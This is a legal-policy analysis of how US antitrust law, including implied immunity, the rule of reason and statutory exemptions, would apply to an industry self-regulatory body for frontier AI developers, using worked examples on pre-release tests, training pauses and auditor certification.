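Thomas's April claim about FINRA is partly right. The statute matters, but it contains no general antitrust exemption for FINRA. FINRA's protection comes from court decisions about particular conduct. The New York Stock Exchange was registered under the same statute when it lost to Harold Silver, and the exchange's rule on salespeople's pay received no immunity in *Jacobi*. Nasdaq's dealers belonged to the NASD and still paid to settle price-fixing claims.

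Google's list of precedents for a FARO, which includes state bar associations and the American Medical Association, supports the same conclusion. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), decided ten days before *Gordon*, the Supreme Court held that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers was illegal price fixing, even though the state bar that enforced it was a state agency. In 1979 the FTC ordered the American Medical Association to stop restricting doctors' advertising. Neither organization could rely on its role in writing rules for its profession as a defense.

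Congress could therefore write a statute under which an AI body's rules are immune, but a body without such a statute gains no immunity by resembling FINRA. An executive order cannot grant that immunity, because only Congress can repeal or limit the Sherman Act. The President can tell the Justice Department not to sue, but customers, excluded rivals and state attorneys general still could. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a claim for damages, so they could sue after that President has left office.

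Thomas's suggestion about the Defense Production Act is consistent with this, because the President would be using an antitrust defense that Congress already provided in that Act for companies that take part in certain government-sponsored agreements. But the defense covers only what companies do under such an agreement, and the Act exists to serve national defense, so it suits tests for cyber and biological weapons better than it suits a general program of AI safety.

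### A 30-day test before release

Suppose an AI body bars its members from releasing a new frontier model until the body has tested it for 30 days and passed it. A small developer has a model ready that it expects to earn $1 million a day. The delay costs it $30 million, which an antitrust court would triple to $90 million if the developer won. The developer claims that the larger members, which already sell similar models, wrote the rule to slow down a rival. Whether those members can claim implied immunity under the four factors from *Billing* depends mostly on whether a federal agency backs the rule.

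**A voluntary scheme.** In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, each developer would decide for itself whether to submit a model. If it could also release the model whatever the result, an antitrust court would find little to condemn. The rule in the example goes further, because members promise one another not to release. Congress has not given any agency general power over the release of AI models, so no regulator has authority over the conduct or can be exercising it, even if government scientists help run the tests. The first two factors therefore fail. The third and fourth also fail, because a judgment against the members would not conflict with any regulatory scheme, and no such scheme covers the release of models.

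The members would have to defend the rule on its merits. If the test is genuine and no longer than necessary, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the members might well win. Their position would be weaker if the large cloud companies refused to host untested models, because a developer then could not sell without the body's approval.

If the President issued an executive order naming the Commerce Department as supervisor and telling it to review the body's rules, the order would bind agencies, not developers. The June order, for instance, had several agencies set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Commerce might review the 30-day rule carefully, but it would be exercising a power that Congress had not given it. The first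 factor would therefore fail, and the review could not satisfy the second.

The members' best argument would be that antitrust liability conflicts with federal supervision, since a jury could award $90 million for conduct that a federal official had approved. That would be unfair, but courts imply immunity to reconcile two acts of Congress, and here there is only one. The fourth factor fails for the same reason as before.

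Naming the SEC instead, as the Treasury plan reportedly did, would not help. The SEC has broad power over securities but no power to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. In *Dahl v. Bain*, the buyout firms lost their immunity claim because the SEC could make them disclose information but did not regulate their bidding. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time of the Bloomberg report. If they sold shares to the public, the SEC could require them to tell investors about failed safety tests, but it still could not stop a release. A statute could choose a different supervisor. Congress has given the regulators of futures, electricity and horse racing a role similar to the SEC's, despite the claim in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations.

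The antitrust analysis would change if the President used a power that Congress had already granted. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, it was obeying export controls and had not agreed to anything with OpenAI. If Commerce lawfully ordered each developer to wait 30 days, there would be little agreement among them for section 1 of the Sherman Act to cover, though developers could dispute whether export law allows such an order.

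**A statute with agency approval.** Finally, suppose Congress makes membership compulsory and gives an agency power over the conditions of release. The agency publishes the 30-day rule, hears objections and approves it. All four factors now favor immunity. The third is especially strong because, without immunity, members would owe damages for obeying a rule that federal law required them to follow. The closest precedent is the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. Futures Exchange* decision, in which the CFTC had approved the disputed clearing rule despite arguments that it would harm a new competitor. The small developer could still ask a court to overturn the agency's approval but could not collect treble damages.

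Immunity for the test would not necessarily cover related agreements between developers. Suppose the largest developers privately agree to submit new models only in January and July, so that none of them has to respond to a surprise release in between. This agreement would have no immunity under a narrow reading of the cases, because the agency approved only the test. It might have immunity under the broad reading of *NASD*, since the agency could have stopped it. A court that followed *Billing* might also worry that juries would confuse the agreement with legitimate talks about scheduling tests.

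### An agreed pause in training

A safety test delays one finished product for a stated reason, but a six-month pause, in which members agree not to train any model larger than their current ones, would stop every member from developing better products, including safe ones. Antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, and good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the society could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The case for a pause rests largely on the same claim about competition among AI developers.

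Under a voluntary scheme or an executive order, the pause would lack antitrust immunity for the same reasons as the test, but the members would be much more likely to lose on the merits in a suit over the pause.

The outcome depends on the wording of the statute. If the agency's power covers only the release of models, a pause in training is probably outside it. Thomas's plan would let the SRO audit how developers train their models, but that power does not clearly include stopping the training. Approval of the 30-day test would not help either, because the agency would have to approve the pause itself.

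If Congress expressly let the agency approve pauses, the argument for implied immunity would be even stronger for pauses than for the 30-day test. In *Gordon*, the SEC's power to supervise fixed commissions would have been useless if every fixed commission were illegal, and a power to approve agreed pauses would be just as useless without immunity. The test might survive the rule of reason, so a statute about testing could function without immunity.

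A simpler solution is for the agency to order the pause, so that each developer stops because the law requires it. The government would then have to take responsibility for a decision that Hassabis would let the standards body coordinate. Developers might still need protection for the preparatory talks, in which they would share how much computing power they have and what they plan to train.

### What the statute would need to say

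Congress could say nothing about antitrust and let the courts apply the *Billing* factors. In the third version of the example, the members should win. But the banks in *Billing* waited more than five years for a final answer. Developers facing treble damages would be cautious for years about sharing test results, even though the body is supposed to encourage that sharing. An express exemption is better for them, and it can be better for competition too, because Congress can set the exemption's limits in advance.

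The limits of the exemption matter more than the exemption itself. Thomas's phrase "safety coordination" could cover the private release calendar if the parties to it said its purpose was safety. Congress could instead exempt developers when they obey or enforce a rule the agency has approved, and when they meet to draft one with a government official present. It could exclude any agreement on prices, customers or pay, and any agreement on release dates that goes beyond an approved rule.

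A savings clause should then preserve antitrust law for everything else and mention antitrust by name, because the Exchange Act's general clause about "any and all" remedies did not stop the Supreme Court from finding immunity in *Billing*. Congress must also say that the exemption prevails over the savings clause, because copying only the Telecommunications Act's clause, which the Court considered in *Trinko*, would probably rule out implied immunity even for the approved 30-day test.

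The exemption would depend on the agency's approval of each rule, which conflicts with the speed that makes an SRO attractive. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter. In April Thomas proposed that minor changes, including new benchmarks, take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them. Yet a small change in the passing score can decide whether a rival's model reaches the market. The agency could approve in advance a method for updating the tests, and review in full any change that affects which models pass. If the agency misses a deadline, the rule might take effect so that work can continue, but the exemption would not apply until the agency had examined the rule.

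A developer whose model fails also needs a hearing and an appeal. The New York Stock Exchange lost its defense in *Silver* because it refused a hearing. The developer should see the test results and have a chance to answer them. The people who judge the answer should not work for the developer's competitors. That is a real risk under Thomas's proposal, which would fill the technical committees partly with staff on loan from member companies. At the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, just two volunteers with commercial interests discredited a competitor's boiler device. Developers that are not members should have the same right of appeal.

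An appeal that takes a year would be no use to a developer whose model is out of date in six months. The Cato Institute (2026) recommends that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency, choose one federal court to hear these cases, and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals.

Finally, the agency should have to consider competition before it approves a rule. In *Billing*, the Court thought antitrust suits less necessary partly because the SEC had this duty. For the 30-day test, the agency might ask whether ten days would be enough for a modest update to a model that had already passed. CAISI was set up to evaluate models and has no particular expertise in competition, so the statute could have the FTC or the Justice Department advise it publicly.

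### Few members, each of them powerful

An AI body might have only a dozen members. A small group of large companies can reach an understanding more easily than FINRA's thousands of brokerage firms, and the body could hardly expel one of them. Thomas concedes that a small membership concentrates power, but he argues that an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. He also expects each developer to want strict scrutiny of its rivals, because any rule burdens some developers more than others.

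Both replies are partly persuasive. An agency could realistically examine every frontier release. But rivals watch each other only when their interests differ. Nasdaq's market makers all earned more from wide spreads, and they harassed dealers who narrowed them. AI developers may disagree about a particular biosecurity test but all prefer a slower release schedule or a light penalty.

### Capture and the protection of incumbents

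Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it, and that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

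The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares a body funded by developers to the credit rating agencies, which, before the 2008 crisis, rated their own customers. It proposes that no money from AI companies be used to define what counts as safe. Thomas would collect the money from companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold it. That would weaken the pressure from individual developers, but some of the largest sellers of computing power, including Google, also develop frontier models.

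Thomas's main defense is the board's independent majority. This is sensible, but it lasts only as long as the rule that requires it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives control its board. If that is correct, Congress would do better to set the composition of an AI body's board by statute.

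Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that self-regulation could play a limited part, but warns against a system that locks in the advantages of a few established companies. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance will not keep anyone out. This is probably true of the direct cost, but it does not answer the complaint about delay in the worked example. A company already selling a popular model can wait 30 days more easily than one with no other product.

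### Foreign and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer may never deal with an American regulator. Hassabis would apply the tests to such models anyway but does not explain how. Thomas would put the burden on the companies that deploy them in the United States. Under his proposal, the supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and only those could be deployed. For closed foreign models, cloud companies could offer access only after the SRO had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas acknowledges that a determined individual could still reach an unapproved model.

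The arrangement for open-weight models is safer under antitrust law than certification by the SRO, because a government agency makes the decision. Certification would let American developers help decide whether a foreign competitor may enter their market, and some of the cloud companies enforcing the decision would also be competitors. The agency should therefore have to review every refusal, even if the foreign developer has no seat in the organization.

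### No experienced supervisor

The SEC has supervised SROs since the 1930s, but no agency has comparable experience with AI. Thomas admits that every candidate has drawbacks: the SEC cannot evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, and a new agency could take years to build. He prefers CAISI for its technical skill. But its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at a Commerce Department center with a similar name and role, apparently CAISI's successor, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

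Thomas does not expect any supervisor to be independent, since the President can now remove the heads of agencies at will. He relies on the SRO's board for independence instead. An independent board may protect the rules from political pressure, but it does not give the agency the expertise to judge them. Covino, who favors self-regulation modeled on that of the electric grid, also says that Congress must create or designate a technically competent supervisor.

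The Cato Institute would divide the work among several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards. Private bodies would test and audit, but decisions to block a model or punish a developer would stay with the government or take effect only after agency review.

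A body that only publishes test results would carry less antitrust risk because it restrains trade very little. Competition among evaluators would also limit each one's power, though developers might then look for the most lenient. Congress would still have to give every supervising agency clear authority over AI models, since a health agency's general interest in biological threats would not satisfy the first *Billing* factor.

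More broadly, the Cato article criticizes securities self-regulation for gradually turning into federal administration as the SEC's powers grew, and it predicts that constitutional law will push an AI body in the same direction. Antitrust law would add to that pressure, because members are best protected where the agency has examined and approved their conduct. Developers that want both a private organization's speed and a regulated one's immunity will have to give up some of each.

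## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: a self-regulator without a supervisor

In September 2026, after the White House's draft order on an AI self-regulatory organization stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with their own body. They plan to write safety standards for frontier AI developers without a federal agency to approve them. Doing without agency approval will save them a good deal of time, but it leaves the body with no basis for implied antitrust immunity.

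### What the three developers are planning

OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article traced the idea to Demis Hassabis's July proposal, although he had wanted a body under federal oversight. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of December 6, there was no public sign that it had launched.

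The founders of the tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled it on FINRA. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The authority's enforcement powers remain unclear. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, so the details may change.

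These accounts do not list Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the founders. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the sharpest criticism from a competitor, accusing the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

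Unlike brokerage firms, which have to join FINRA, developers could stay out of the Standards Authority without breaking any law. Its influence would depend on how many customers, insurers and cloud companies insist on its approval. As more of them do, the body could do more for safety, but it could also do more harm to a developer it turns away.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg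 drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The text has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and measures to stop their models from hacking other systems. Each company will have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and a committee of its board will review the findings.

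The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force took charge of the accord and adopted a charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, chairs the task force. On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on dates, which are listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire its auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

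Courts imply antitrust immunity from a statute that gives an agency power over the conduct in question, and the accord rests on no such statute or power. Trump called it "morally binding", and it may well put pressure on the companies because they made their promises in public, but a signatory that never hires an auditor breaks no law by ignoring it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse. The signatories treated regulation as something for later, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

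Encouragement from officials does not confer antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said that even if officials had tacitly approved, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained". Congress had provided a specific procedure for approving such programs, and the companies had not used it. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC in 2025, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force, but his presence would not protect the AI companies from a private antitrust suit.

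The accord itself carries little antitrust risk, because a company that promises to audit its own models does not restrain trade. A plaintiff would need to show that competitors had agreed on something they would otherwise decide separately, such as when to release a model or which auditors to accept. If there were evidence of such an agreement, the plaintiff would probably also quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told reporters after the September meeting that developers were "moving together as one".

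The accord overlaps awkwardly with the Standards Authority. Its three founders must hire auditors by December 31, probably before the Standards Authority has certified any. The founders would then help write the certification standards while having an interest in their own auditors passing.

### Lawful without immunity

Ordinary antitrust law would apply to everything the Standards Authority does. The Authority would lack FINRA's regulatory immunity, so a member it punished could also sue for breach of contract.

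This still leaves the Authority plenty of room to set standards. Private bodies write many of the technical standards that American industry uses, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. Common standards let buyers compare products and can help an unknown company win customers who would otherwise stay with a familiar one.

The three planned tasks carry different antitrust risks. Publishing a method for testing models does not restrain developers who are free to ignore it. Sharing incident reports is riskier, because a detailed account of a failure can show competitors what a developer is building and when it will be ready. The body could reduce that risk by having its own staff receive the reports and pass on only what other developers need to fix the same problem. Certifying auditors is riskier still if customers will not accept an uncertified one, because competitors could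 then use certification to exclude a rival.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) is a warning for any such body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A company that made plastic conduit, tubing for electrical wires, had won preliminary approval for it. Steel conduit makers then recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Although they had followed the association's rules, a jury found the largest steel conduit maker liable under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Justice Brennan wrote that private standards can benefit consumers if they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

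The steel companies had to pack a meeting because the association had thousands of other members, an obstacle that three founders writing the rules of their own body would not face.

### When the body rejects an auditor

Suppose the Standards Authority opens in 2027, and the three largest cloud companies host only models that a certified auditor has examined. A small developer of open-weight models earns $2 million a month from customers on those clouds. It hires an auditing firm that specializes in such models, but the Standards Authority refuses to certify the firm, so the cloud companies drop the model. Some customers move to smaller hosts, but the developer still loses $1.5 million a month, or $9 million over six months. If it won an antitrust suit, treble damages would be $27 million.

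The developer must first prove an agreement, because section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover decisions that a company makes alone. That should not be hard to do for the certification rules. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams could not escape section 1 merely by licensing their logos through a jointly owned company. Developers that write rules through a jointly controlled body are in a similar position. They would have a better defense if independent staff had written the rules and judged the application.

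An agreement with the cloud companies is harder to prove, because each is free to refuse the model on its own for fear of liability if it is unsafe. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required a complaint to contain facts that suggest an agreement, since companies often behave alike without one. The developer might find such facts in a membership contract that lets members host only certified models, or in a message in which the Standards Authority asked the cloud companies to drop its model. Google would invite suspicion as a founder of the body, a competing developer and a host. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

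Without such evidence, the developer can still challenge the certification rules and argue that they harmed it through the cloud companies' refusals. But the founders would reply that the cloud companies made their own choice and caused the loss.

The developer must also show that the refusal was unreasonable. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a court could condemn it per se if the defendants controlled something the developer needed to compete and had no plausible justification. The large clouds might meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, since a check on auditors' competence has an obvious legitimate use. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court divided into three steps in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018):

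1. The plaintiff shows that the restraint substantially harmed competition in a defined market.
2. The defendants show that it also had a benefit for competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could have achieved that benefit with less harm.

A small developer is most likely to fail at the first step. If its customers switched to another cheap open-weight model, the developer has suffered a loss, but the market may be as competitive as before. Its case would be stronger with evidence that the Standards Authority had rejected most auditors willing to work on open-weight models, and that prices for hosted models had then risen.

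At the second step, the founders should be careful about defending their rules on safety grounds, because the Supreme Court rejected that defense of a ban on competitive bidding in *Professional Engineers* (1978). They have a better argument that certification gives customers useful information, since customers cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a worthless one. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court took a similar argument seriously when dentists defended limits on advertising that patients would find hard to check.

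The developer could then point to milder measures. The Standards Authority might have certified the firm provisionally, had a second auditor repeat the disputed tests, or published its doubts and let the cloud companies judge for themselves.

Antitrust law does not require a hearing, but one could change the outcome. The Standards Authority would have to name a defect in the auditor, such as having nobody who can test for biological risks. The auditor might then hire such a person and win its certificate, avoiding a lawsuit. If it could not, the founders would have a record of a legitimate reason for refusing the certificate. If the only stated objection was that the auditor works mainly with open-weight models, the record would instead help the developer. The Standards Authority should let the developer take part as well as the auditor, since the developer bears most of the loss.

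The refusal would look most like a boycott if employees of the founders decided the case under an unpublished criterion and then urged the cloud companies to act on their decision. A pattern of decisions could do as much damage as an incriminating document. If the Standards Authority had certified every auditor that worked for a founder and rejected most of the others, a court might doubt that competence was the real test. Its defense would be much stronger if people with no stake in a developer applied published criteria and each cloud company decided for itself how to respond.

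The auditing firm could also sue. It loses a whole class of customers, and harm to competition among auditors may be easier to show than harm to competition among models. But developers buy audits rather than sell them, so they have a less obvious motive for shutting an auditor out.

### Legal protection short of immunity

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because existing law offers several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The rejected auditor's position would differ under each of three existing procedures and a proposed exemption.

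**Business review letters.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The Department replies with only its present intention, based on the facts they disclosed, but it says it has never brought a criminal case over a plan it had cleared after full disclosure. The letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, so the small developer could still seek its $27 million, although a judge might give some weight to the Department's view that the certification rules were reasonable.

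A letter is most useful before the body opens, when its founders can still change the rules. It would help less with a decision nobody had foreseen, such as rejecting this auditor.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits what private plaintiffs can win. Courts must apply the rule of reason to an eligible organization's work on voluntary standards. If the organization notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting that work, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual damages. The Standards Authority would then owe the developer $9 million instead of $27 million.

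To qualify, an organization needs procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body controlled by three developers would have trouble showing balance, so Gomez's complaint about who gets to participate has some legal force. The Act covers using a standard to check whether a product conforms to it, but it is unclear whether this includes certifying the people who do the checking. It does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

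The largest gap is that Congress limited damages for the organization but not for its members, competitors that take part in its work and stand to benefit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore still face treble damages, as could any cloud company that joined the agreement.

Thomas suggested using voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act as a stopgap until Congress acts. Before the government can sponsor an agreement, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's national defense purpose. A federal official chairs the meetings where the companies draft the agreement, and the antitrust agencies monitor how they carry it out. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

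The Act's defense for participants extends to state antitrust claims and private suits. Companies must prove that they acted within the agreement, and they lose the defense if their purpose was to violate antitrust law. If the agreement specified which auditors could examine models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and the cloud companies had joined it, the defense might fully protect their refusal to host the model.

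But such agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. The procedure would also involve federal officials in the body's work, which the founders could not secure through the stalled executive order.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption, linked to Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, had not become law by mid-September. How much it would help the Standards Authority depends on whether it covers only exchanges of information or also joint decisions about whom to accept.

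Lawfare suggests that Congress could model an AI safety exemption on the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Congress enacted that exemption in 2015 and expressly excluded price fixing, market division and boycotts. An AI exemption with the same limits would let developers exchange test results and warn one another about failures, but it would not protect a joint decision to keep the small developer's model off the cloud platforms.

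### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Courts rarely rule on antitrust class actions within three months, so they had probably not yet tested the theory by early December.

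The subscribers will find it difficult to prove an agreement from a series of public statements. If the executives were asking the government to impose a slowdown, the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects the request. But public statements can still be evidence of an agreement. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., let a suit proceed against four airlines whose executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", or restraint in adding flights. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown happened and left them with worse or more expensive chatbots.

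The suit lends some support to the view that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter them. Lawfare adds that a cautious company may hold back merely because it thinks enforcers might act. Defending even a weak class action is expensive, and immunity or an exemption can end one early.

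The developers' conduct suggests a more limited problem. Three of them announced or confirmed plans for a joint standards body without waiting for an exemption, and OpenAI did not withdraw when the subscribers sued. A joint pause in development carries much greater legal risk, since antitrust law might prevent it, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* An exemption for ordinary safety talks would do little to reduce that risk.

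For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that no exemption is needed but that guidance would help, for instance through prompt business review letters. One respondent said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the experts, so their views are informed but may not represent the profession as a whole.

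One respondent raised a problem for the majority view. To allow a slowdown under existing law, a court or agency would presumably have to weigh lost competition against greater safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Agency guidance cannot change this, since an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The objection matters little for testing standards and incident reports, which can help buyers, a justification that antitrust law recognizes. But it suggests that the respondents who trust the rule of reason are too optimistic about agreements to hold back better models.

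Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse. They would set terms for the safety talks until the government provides real leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, because an exemption would benefit the largest developers whether or not they used it for safety, and a body that can reject auditors could use that power to exclude competitors. But calling the request a ruse implies that the companies do not need the exemption. That is fair when the exemption is for publishing tests, which they can already do, but less fair when it is for a binding slowdown, where the legal obstacle is real and they would need an act of Congress or a government order.
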